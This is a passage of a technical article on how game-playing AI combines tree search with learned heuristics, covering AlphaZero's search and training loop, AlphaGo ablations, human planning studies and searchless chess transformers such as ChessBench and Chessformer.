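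Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be useless. A penalty on running time should also favour heuristics prepared in advance, which is similar to Vendrov's objection about fixed computation budgets.

### Search that makes its own heuristics

Wentworth's kind of search works mostly on subproblems instead of listing whole plans, and it depends on heuristics to decide where to look. These heuristics are often specific to one kind of problem, so a general-purpose search needs a way to produce new ones.

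One way to guide a search is *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line. That line is never longer than the real route, so a search can first explore the squares with the smallest sum of distance travelled and straight-line distance to the exit. The algorithm *A\** (pronounced "A star") works this way. In Sokoban, a program could ignore the way boxes block one another and count the pushes each box would need to reach a target. In a chess endgame, a player can ignore the opponent and count the moves a pawn needs to promote.

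Wentworth notes that these heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with any start and finish in the maze. A search that accepts different goals can also call itself to solve subproblems, such as reaching a key before reaching the door it opens. He expects training to favour this kind of search because one compact procedure handles many problems. The advantage should be smaller in chess, where the final goal never changes, although subgoals such as trapping a knight vary.

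Vendrov accepted much of this. He added a note about Wentworth's arguments to *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. In a reply to Wentworth, he called relaxation a strong reason to expect trained networks to contain something like A\*, contrary to what his post had argued. He thought the argument from subproblems was even stronger, but only for *recurrent* networks, which run the same parameters repeatedly. The transformers that Ruoss and colleagues trained for chess are not recurrent, since they pass each position through a fixed series of layers once.

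He still rejected the compression argument. In his view, networks generalise because training tends to produce parameters with a small sum of squares, which is different from producing a short program. If trained networks really had short descriptions, he argued, people should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 he put the practical limit at about two. Another participant replied that discarding half the parameters was already a lot, and that the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent. They disagreed about which kind of simplicity gradient descent tends to produce, and neither side had looked inside a game-playing network to test it.

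### *The Bitter Lesson*

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay often cited in support of search, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Research on Go followed the same pattern 20 years later.

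But Sutton gives learning as much credit as search. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, but he considers it important in Go, where programs learned a value function by playing against themselves. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. He argues against methods like Shannon's hand-written piece values. A network trained on billions of Stockfish evaluations also uses massive computation, so his essay is no reason to prefer search to learned heuristics.

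If computation keeps getting cheaper, search has a practical advantage. On a faster computer, a search program can look deeper in the same time without retraining. A single-pass network plays the same moves sooner, and it improves only if someone trains it further or replaces it with a better one.

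## The case that strong play needs both

The argument for combining search with learned heuristics is that some game trees are too large to search in full, and learned heuristics can shrink them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. A value network lets the search stop early and use the network's estimate, and a policy network lets it concentrate on the moves with the highest probabilities. A four-ply search that considers 10 moves per position instead of 250 reaches 10,000 positions instead of 3.9 billion.

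Search helps the heuristics in return. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, looking one ply further corrects the count of pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, compares learning to fast, intuitive thinking and planning to slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction it takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The claim that strong play needs both search and learned heuristics applies only to games too large to search completely and too complicated for a perfect rule. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by search alone, and Nim by following a known rule.

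### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The best-known combination of learned heuristics and search is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. A single network acts as both policy network and value network, and it guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) that starts from the current position and adds to the tree one simulation at a time.

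Each simulation begins with *selection*. The program moves down the tree from the root, and in each position it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, and $n$ is how many times the search has tried it. $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, set $c$ to 1.5 for a program of the same type trained on one machine with eight graphics processors.

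Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited a position 9 times. Move A has a probability of 0.7 and an average result of 0.50 over 8 visits. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and a result of 0.55 from its only visit. Their scores are

$$A:\ 0.50+0.7\times\frac{3}{9}=0.73,\qquad B:\ 0.55+0.2\times\frac{3}{2}=0.85$$

The program therefore explores B, although the network gave A more than three times the probability. A move's second term shrinks each time the search tries that move, so the network's probabilities matter most at the start and the search results matter more later.

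When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it (*expansion*) and runs the network on it once (*evaluation*). It stores the move probabilities for future selections and uses the estimated value as the simulation's result. If the game has ended, it uses the actual result instead. It then goes back up the path (*backup*), adding 1 to each move's visit count and updating its average value. The program reverses the value at every ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

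In the example, suppose the new position below B gives the opponent a strong reply, and the network values that position at 0.25 for the first player. B's average falls to 0.40 over two visits. B now scores 0.61 and A scores 0.75, so the next simulation goes to A. If the network had returned 0.65, B would have scored 0.81 and the search would have stayed with B.

Averaging can approximate minimax because the program also uses the selection rule on the opponent's turns, from the opponent's point of view, so most simulations follow replies that are good for the opponent. The two replies to the earlier move led to values of 0.30 and 0.80. If 90 out of 100 simulations follow the first reply, the average is 0.35, close to the minimax value of 0.30.

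When its time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, even if another has a higher average. An average of 0.70 over two visits may result from one bad estimate, while an average of 0.60 over 500 visits probably doesn't. Choosing by visits therefore gives some protection against the optimiser's curse. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, also chose this way, and it searched for longer if the most visited move wasn't also the highest-scoring one.

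### Learning from the search

AlphaZero's network learns from the program's own searches. During training the program plays against itself, and for each position it records the share of visits that each move received, $\pi$, and the final result of the game, $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

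The first term is the error in the predicted result $v$. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the visit shares. The third discourages large parameters.

Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and after 100 simulations the search had visited them 45, 50 and 5 times. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The next search of a similar position starts from these better probabilities, so it can spend more of its simulations further down the tree. Its visit shares should be better still, and they become the next training targets.

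AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters, so its early estimates are worthless, but the rules give the correct result of every finished game. Training for chess took about nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 16 of a newer type to train the network, so most of the hardware was used for search.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this kind of loop *expert iteration*. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. The speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that gap the next apprentice closes.

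The network learns nothing from a search that only repeats its own output. Braun notes that short searches mostly repeat the network's first choice, while very long ones produce too few training games. Braun's program used 300 simulations per move early in training and 800 later. This loop of search and training resembles repeated policy improvement, but the policy improvement theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

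Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of the loop on a 9×9 Hex board. They first trained a network on 400,000 moves from an ordinary MCTS program, which ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that program, so the two were about equally strong.

They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the ordinary one. Running the network halved the search's speed, so the ordinary search could run twice as many simulations in the same time, but with that doubling it won only 56 per cent of games against its original version. On the Elo scale, the search gained about 604 points from the network's guidance and about 42 from doubling the simulations.

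The experiment also shows why AlphaZero learns from all the visit shares and not just the chosen move. Anthony and colleagues trained one network each way. The two predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Confusing two moves with nearly equal shares probably does little harm, and a network trained only on the chosen move can't learn that.

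The full loop also trained a better Hex network than REINFORCE did. The final program, which used search, beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion.

### AlphaGo without some of its parts

AlphaGo had more separate parts than AlphaZero, and Silver and colleagues measured the effect of removing some of them. Its policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions. Its value network learned from games that a stronger version of the policy network played against itself. At the leaves of the search, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout by a much faster and less accurate policy.

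Each version had five seconds per move. The versions without the policy network still had a simple learned policy, based on small patterns of stones, to guide the search.

| Search guided by | Leaves evaluated by | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| Simple patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
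| Simple patterns | Value network | 1655 |
| Simple patterns | Rollouts | 1457 |
| No search (policy network's move) | None | 1517 |

Removing the value network lowered the full program's rating by 474 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and replacing the policy network with simple patterns lowered it by 813. Removing the search lowered it by 1,373. The three versions that combined the policy network with a search each won at least 96 per cent of their games against the policy network alone.

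The policy network alone did better in individual matchups than its rating predicts. The version that used simple patterns, the value network and rollouts was rated 560 points higher, which predicts a score of 96 per cent, but it won only 52 per cent of their games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 67, far below the prediction. The policy network alone also won 78 per cent of its games against the search that used only simple patterns and rollouts. With five seconds per move, a strong heuristic without search could match or beat a poorly guided search.

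The table suggests that each part contributes, but it can't show whether search adds more to a good heuristic than to a bad one. That would require a rating for the simple patterns without search, which the tournament didn't include.

### Why imitation helps a search

It isn't obvious why adding the policy network made AlphaGo so much stronger. The network only predicted what a strong human would play, and AlphaGo already had two ways of estimating how likely each move was to win.

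The most likely explanation is the time limit. AlphaGo uses the policy network to guide its search simulations, not to choose the move it plays. The policy network can rank 250 legal moves in one evaluation, whereas ranking them with the value network would take 250 evaluations at every position in the search tree.

The most useful move to search may be a bad one to play without searching. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a type of sacrifice wins one time in ten and otherwise loses, and a safe alternative is worth 0.5. Playing the sacrifice unchecked has an expected value of 0.1. If search can determine whether the sacrifice works, the program can play it when it wins and the safe move otherwise, for an expected value of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. A policy network should therefore give such moves enough probability for the search to check them.

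AlphaGo's developers trained a second policy network further by reinforcement learning, and it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that imitated humans. Yet AlphaGo played better when the imitating network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaZero's training targets are better suited to guiding a search because they record the share of search visits each move received.

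Another possible explanation is that the policy network keeps the search away from strange positions that the value network overrates. If this were the main benefit, the policy network should help most when the search relies on the value network alone, but it added 522 points in that case and 959 when the search used only rollouts. The comparison is rough because rollouts make errors too and the version with simple patterns and rollouts used no graphics processors. Giving the pattern-guided versions much more time per move would be a better test.

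Under a time limit, a better heuristic can also make the program play worse. Silver and colleagues built a larger policy network and averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69 per cent of its games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5 per cent, because each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds instead of 4.8.

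### Stockfish and the opposite mix

Stockfish combines a fast evaluation with a very large search. Against AlphaZero, it searched about 60 million positions per second, while AlphaZero searched about 60,000.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so Stockfish first played out the captures and checks in a *quiescence search*. That prevents the mistake in Shannon's exchange of queens.

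Stockfish's main search used minimax with alpha–beta pruning, along with shortcuts that can occasionally miss a good move. In one of them, *null-move pruning*, the program checks what happens if a player passes. If that player's position is still good enough to rule out the line, the program drops it, because a real move is nearly always better than passing. Stockfish also searched promising lines more deeply than others. These hand-written rules do much the same job as AlphaZero's policy network.

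With 30 legal moves per position and the best possible alpha–beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, so searching a thousand times as many positions lets a program look only about four plies further ahead. AlphaZero gave up that depth for better evaluations and a better choice of lines.

In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57 per cent, or a lead of about 52 Elo points. It also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. The position counts exaggerate the difference in computation, since AlphaZero's large network does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's weighted sum. AlphaZero also ran on four specialised processors that Stockfish couldn't use.

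The match doesn't settle which mix is better, because Stockfish has since replaced the weighted sum with its trained network. On the engine rating list mentioned earlier, Stockfish is ahead of Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design. Strong programs can clearly mix search and heuristics in very different proportions. We can safely say that the best chess engines use both, but this tells us little about how much of each a program needs.

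### How people combine them

People also combine heuristics with search, and they appear to search further as they gain experience. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4×9 board. They modelled each player as a search program with a heuristic evaluation, which counts patterns on the board and sometimes misses one. For the players it was fitted to, the model predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. It predicted people's choices well only when it included the evaluation, the tree search and the lapses of attention.

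In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' heuristic evaluations became slightly worse, which reduced the gain by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with worse evaluations than the laboratory players, both evaluation and planning depth improved.

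These depths come from fitting a model to people's moves, so they depend on the model's assumptions. Its estimates of four to six moves are higher than players' own accounts suggest, and they fall if the model can stop searching once further search is unlikely to change its choice. Estimated depth still increased with experience when the researchers varied that stopping rule.

In an experiment that allowed 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, players with more time planned further ahead but were no stronger. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning.

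Better pattern recognition may allow deeper planning. In a memory test, the stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses for evaluation. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise these patterns faster, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time.

Beginners seem to search much less. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line, how much it blocks the opponent's, and how close it is to the centre. It usually picks moves with higher scores.

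The model estimates whether a game is fair by playing a handful of simulated games against itself. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge the same thing from the rules alone. The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their average answers, compared with 66 per cent for a version that searched about five plies deep and 60 per cent for MCTS. The spread of the model's answers was closest to that of people's when it simulated five to seven games.

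Another 302 people played some of the games for the first time. On average, the one-move model gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper version did. It was the best of the tested models in 37 of 41 games, although deeper versions did about as well towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left. The deeper version plays closer to perfectly, but Collins and colleagues were modelling beginners. Their results are consistent with people starting with general heuristics and very little search, then searching deeper with practice.

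The review by Kuperwajs and colleagues describes a theory of human planning similar to AlphaZero's method. In the *plan-until-habit* model, a person thinks a few steps ahead and then relies on values learned from experience to judge what comes after. The review also discusses proposals that the habit system learns from the results of planning as well as from direct experience, much as the apprentice in expert iteration learns from the search.

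## Chess with and without search

The cleanest way to measure what search adds is to have the same network play with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues did this with the AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero networks, in a tournament that also included Stockfish and the searchless players they had trained to imitate Stockfish.

### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues built their data set, ChessBench, from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. The games contain about 530 million distinct positions, and Stockfish evaluated the legal moves in these positions to produce 15.3 billion training examples. Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on these examples. The transformers had 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters.

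The three networks reached tournament ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 with one-ply look-ahead. Stockfish reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same limit it had when it labelled the data. The largest network was 412 points behind Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9 per cent in games between them.

A larger network might close some of that gap. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. If every further doubling added 40, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, to around 300 billion parameters. That is a crude extrapolation from three networks, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether size alone would be enough.

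In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained 9-million-parameter networks on a million games, giving Stockfish between 50 and 500 milliseconds to evaluate each position. The networks solved between 83 and 85 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, with no upward trend as Stockfish's time increased. At that size, the network's capacity seems to limit its performance.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three kinds of training on 40 million examples each. A network that rated moves and one that rated positions were within 12 Elo points of each other, and both were about 250 points stronger than one that learned only to predict Stockfish's best move. They suspect that the best-move network did worse mainly because its examples contained less information, since they left out how good the other moves were, so not all of the 250 points should be credited to one-ply look-ahead.

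### The same networks, three ways

The AlphaZero and Leela networks each have a policy output and a value output, so the same network can choose moves in a single pass, with one-ply look-ahead, or with a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues ran the tree search with 400 simulations per move.

| Network | Single pass | One-ply look-ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
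| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Every pair of players in the tournament met 400 times, and the margins of error on these ratings are between 16 and 25 points. Search raised Leela's rating by 440 points over one-ply look-ahead. The expected score of the one-ply player against the searching one is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{440/400}}\approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points from 100 games. The single-pass player is 566 points behind, which predicts about 4 points from 100 games. AlphaZero's gaps of 478 and 693 points predict about 6 and 2.

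Leela's one-ply and searching players also played other programs on Lichess, where they were rated 2318 and 2620. This smaller gap of 302 points corresponds to an expected score of 15 per cent for the one-ply player against the searching one. The ratings are based on only 46 games by one player and 44 by the other.

Search did not always take extra time. On a single specialised processor, Leela took 4.3 milliseconds per move in a single pass, 117 with one-ply look-ahead and 116 with 400 simulations. As Ruoss and colleagues ran the players, the 400-simulation search therefore gained 440 points over one-ply look-ahead without taking longer. The one-ply player was slow because the program evaluated the legal moves one after another, and a better program would evaluate them together. Compared with single-pass play, the search took 27 times as long and gained 566 points.

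A search's strength also depends on how it divides its time. To label the data, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad, or about 1.5 seconds per position. When Ruoss and colleagues instead gave Stockfish 1.5 seconds for the whole position, so that it could spend less time on bad moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935.

### How searchless the players were

All the networks in the tournament learned from search, so the table measures only the value of searching during play. It can't show how strong the networks would have become without search in their training.

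The best searchless ratings also depend on one-ply look-ahead, which was worth 126 points to Leela over single-pass play and 215 to AlphaZero.

Ruoss and colleagues' own player had some help from Stockfish during games. They had trained the network with every forced mate given a win percentage of 100, so it could not tell a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game it could have mated in three but chose a move that mated in five. Doing this once is harmless, but the network has no memory of its earlier moves, so it might switch from one winning plan to another between turns and eventually blunder or let the game drift to a draw. To prevent this, the program consulted Stockfish whenever the network rated its top five moves all above 99 per cent. If Stockfish agreed with those ratings, the program played whichever of the five moves Stockfish preferred. The help applied only in positions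 that were already winning, but converting a won position is part of playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues give no rating for the network without the help.

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't detect repetitions because it receives only the current position. The program therefore sets a move's win percentage to 50 if the move would make a position occur for the third time. This keeps the program from accidentally repeating its way to a draw when it is winning, but the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

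Unlike the 270-million-parameter transformer, AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish received the earlier moves. They were also trained differently, so any difference in performance between Leela's network and the transformer could have several causes. Comparing one network with and without search avoids most of these problems because its training and inputs stay the same.

### Which Leela network played

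Ruoss and colleagues describe T82, the Leela network they tested, as convolutional. They took it from the Leela project's website and note that its exact architecture was unpublished at the time. A convolutional network, such as AlphaZero's, builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of squares, while a transformer can relate any two squares directly.

T82 was almost certainly a transformer. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, the list they used, gives the file's full name as T82-768x15x24h. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes the network with that name as a transformer with about 109 million parameters, and explains "24h" as 24 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate squares to one another. The mistake may have come from the list's column headings, "Filters" and "Blocks", which are terms for convolutional networks.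 The list uses the same headings for BT4, which is certainly a transformer.

The correction doesn't affect the 440-point gap, but it means that Leela's strong results without search are not evidence that convolutional networks can match transformers at chess. It also means that the network in the table has the same design as the one researchers later examined for signs of internal look-ahead.

### A better network

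Newer networks play better without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the chessboard. It represents the position as 64 squares and learns which squares are related in that position, for example because a rook could move between them. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer reads the position as a line of text, in which opposite corners of the board are far apart even though a bishop can move between them in one turn.

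The strongest Chessformer has 191 million parameters and learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching about 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues tested it in a tournament modelled on the one run by Ruoss and colleagues, and fixed the rating of that group's largest network at 2299 so that ratings from the two tournaments could be compared.

Chessformer reached a rating of 2374 in a single pass and 2466 with one-ply look-ahead. The single-pass player outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' network while doing about 1/56 of the arithmetic per move. Most of that reduction comes from evaluating the position once instead of once per legal move.

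The benefit of one-ply look-ahead varies between networks. The table includes an earlier Chessformer with 240 million parameters and an older convolutional Leela network that Monroe and colleagues used for comparison. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a 1,000-game test of this Chessformer against Ruoss and colleagues' network.

| Network | Single pass | One-ply look-ahead | Gain |
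|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela, convolutional | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Chessformer (2024) | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Chessformer (2026) | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

The weakest network gained the most, but the others showed no clear pattern. Every gain was much smaller than the 440 or 478 points that 400 simulations added.

Chessformer's rating of 2466 is almost the same as AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations. This suggests that a modern network looking one ply ahead is in the same range as an older network using 400 simulations, but the ratings come from different tournaments that share only a few players, so they don't prove that the two are equally strong. Comparing a new searchless player with an old searching one can make learned heuristics appear to have caught up with search, although adding search to the new network would put it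 well ahead again.

Monroe and colleagues tested that last step by putting Chessformer into the full Leela engine and playing it against the same engine with the convolutional network, which has about the same number of parameters. The engines played 2,000 games at each of three speeds. At the fastest, each side had roughly eight seconds for the whole game plus a small increment per move, enough for about 160,000 simulations with the convolutional network.

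| Simulations per game | Chessformer's lead (Elo) | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 112 | 846 | 223 | 931 |
| 320,000 | 111 | 806 | 186 | 1,008 |
| 640,000 | 105 | 779 | 190 | 1,031 |

A lead of more than 100 points is large for a top engine. Monroe and colleagues note that the 14 months of development between Stockfish 16 and Stockfish 17 added about 46 points in a similar test. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three online tournaments that Stockfish entered, including a knockout cup where they beat it in the final.

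Without search, Chessformer led the convolutional network by 278 points in single-pass play and by 298 with one-ply look-ahead. When both sides used search, the lead was less than half as large. The obvious explanation is that search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes, so a better network matters less. The test conditions may also explain part of the difference, since the two tests used different openings and about half the full-engine games were draws, which pull scores towards even. But the lead hardly changed when the engines had four times as much time, so there is no sign that a little more search would make the choice of network irrelevant.

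A network can also evaluate some positions more accurately than a deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game against Stockfish in which Leela reached a lost position and set up a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which normally means a near-certain win, for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. In a single evaluation of the critical position, the 2024 Chessformer assigned a probability of 76 per cent to a draw and 93 per cent of its move probability to the only move that held. A search can confirm a fortress only by showing that every attempt to make progress fails, which may take longer lines than it can examine, whereas a network may recognise the pattern of pieces. Monroe and Chalmers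 chose this position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a network is right and a deep search wrong.

### Training a network to play alone

Leela's networks are trained to guide a search, which may not best prepare them to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out two mismatches. The network learns to copy the share of visits a search gives each move, which can favour moves worth examining but not worth playing. It also learns from games played with search, where the positions differ from those it reaches when playing alone.

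To correct both, they took a released version of BT4, which matches the 2026 Chessformer in its dimensions and its puzzle score, and trained it further by having it play itself without search. The method resembles REINFORCE, except that the network learns from each move without waiting for the end of the game. Let $v(s)$ be the network's estimate of the expected score for whoever has the turn in position $s$. The *advantage* of a move that leads to $s'$ is

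$$A=\big(1-v(s')\big)-v(s)$$

where $1-v(s')$ converts the opponent's prospects into the player's own. If a position looks worth 0.50 and the opponent's prospects after the move are 0.40, the advantage is 0.10, and training makes the move more probable.

Training of this kind can settle on a favourite move too early. Once a move's probability is close to zero, the network never tries it and so can't learn that it was good. Miłosz and colleagues' main version therefore added the penalty

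$$\beta\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original network's probability for a move, $\pi_\theta$ is the new network's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty becomes large when the new network gives a very low probability to a move that the original network rated as likely. Without such a penalty, the trained network put 99.9 per cent of its probability on a single four-ply opening.

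After 2,000 training steps on about two million positions, the best version gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. It scored 52 per cent in 1,000 games against the original network. These results may overstate the gain, since this was the best of many settings that Miłosz and colleagues tried. They also trained each version only once, so the ranking of the top versions could change if they repeated the experiment.

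For comparison, a network of the same design gained 92 points from one-ply look-ahead in Monroe and colleagues' tournament. Correcting the mismatch between training and play therefore recovered only a little of what search provides. Longer training might recover more, since two thousand steps is a short run.

The extra training mostly promoted moves that the original network had nearly chosen. On a set of 100,000 Lichess puzzles, the original network played a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and in 71 per cent of these the right move was its second choice. The main version corrected 1,595 of these errors. It corrected about 41 per cent of those where the original had given the right move a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05.

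Miłosz and colleagues also examined six of the corrected positions in detail. In five, the original's value output rated the winning move well above the one its policy output ranked first. In one, the value output rated a queen sacrifice as a certain forced mate, yet the policy output ranked it third. The researchers chose these positions as examples, but the pattern fits Monroe and colleagues' results, in which switching from the policy output to one-ply look-ahead raised Chessformer's puzzle score from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent. A network's value output may rate a position correctly even when its policy output does not favour the move that leads to it.

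### Forced mates

Forced mates directly test calculation, because a mating line either works or it doesn't. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original network in single-pass play on 20,000 positions at each depth from mate in one to mate in four, and on 4,465 positions with mate in exactly five. A position counted as solved only if every move the network chose kept a forced mate.

| Forced mate in | Solved | Implied success on the first move |
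|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer mates are harder partly because the network has to find more moves in a row. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If the network solved those as often as it solved the other mates in four, it must have found the first move in about $58.0/77.2$, or 75 per cent, of cases. The true figure is probably lower, because positions where the network finds the first move are likely to be easier than average. So the first move itself is harder to find in longer mates, as we would expect if the network is less reliable when the result is further away.

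Search finds mates of this length with little trouble. A mate in five is nine plies long, and with 30 legal moves per position and the best possible pruning, a full search to that depth examines about ten million positions. Stockfish would need less than a second at the speed it reached against AlphaZero. The additional training raised the network's success on mates in four from 77 to 81 per cent, still well below what search can achieve.

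Forced mates favour search more than chess as a whole does, because the lines are short and end in an exact result. They are also a small part of most games. A player that misses a quarter of mates in four can still win if it reaches overwhelming positions often enough.

### Why puzzle scores mislead

Researchers often report puzzle results alongside ratings because puzzles are quick to run and easy to score, but players with similar puzzle results can differ in strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the 270-million-parameter transformer solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and AlphaZero, which searched with 400 simulations, solved 95.6 per cent. AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 73 per cent in games against the transformer.

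*How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), Leela Chess Zero's reply to the first version of the paper, also used puzzles. It reported that BT4's policy output solved more of them than the best DeepMind network did with one-ply look-ahead. Monroe and colleagues later found that Chessformer's policy output solved 93.5 per cent of puzzles and the DeepMind network 94.2 per cent, but Chessformer's policy output was 75 points stronger in games.

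Miłosz and colleagues showed that a network can get better at chess puzzles while getting worse at playing games. They trained a copy of their starting network on puzzle solutions alone, for the same 2,000 steps, and tested it on puzzles it hadn't seen. Its score rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent on the set of 100,000 puzzles, and from 60 to 68 per cent on a harder set. These were the largest improvements in the study, but the network lost about 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

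Their explanation is that the network learned from positions someone else selected, rather than those that arise in its own games. Another, simpler reason may be that every puzzle has a special solution, while most positions in a game call for an ordinary developing or defensive move. A network that has seen only puzzles could easily learn to look for a brilliant move where there isn't one.

Another version, pushed to spread its probability over many moves, still solved 83 per cent of the 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original. A high puzzle score is therefore not enough to show that a searchless network plays as well as a searching one.

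### The "grandmaster" label

Ruoss and colleagues call their network's rating of 2895 against humans grandmaster level, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses the same phrase for BT4. Miłosz and colleagues write "master" instead because they think the evidence doesn't support "grandmaster".

Miłosz and colleagues object mainly to the source of the ratings. People earn the grandmaster title in over-the-board tournaments, while the 2895 rating comes from online blitz, where players get much higher ratings than equally strong players get over the board. The same network was rated 2299 against programs. Outside online blitz, the only record they found for any searchless network was a five-game exhibition against an opponent rated 2100. Nobody had tested one at classical time controls, which give each player hours for a game.

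The 2895 rating is also based on only 174 games. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the claim holds only against human opponents, and that people who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses, because it nearly always chooses the same move in the same position.

Chess experts of at least National Master strength who reviewed the games described the network as an aggressive player that often sacrificed pieces for long-term pressure and set its opponents difficult problems. In one game it sacrificed a piece unsoundly, according to Stockfish's analysis, but won because its human opponent made a mistake six moves later. Chess programs exploited this style, and in most of its losses to them, the network made a single decisive tactical mistake that the opponent refuted.

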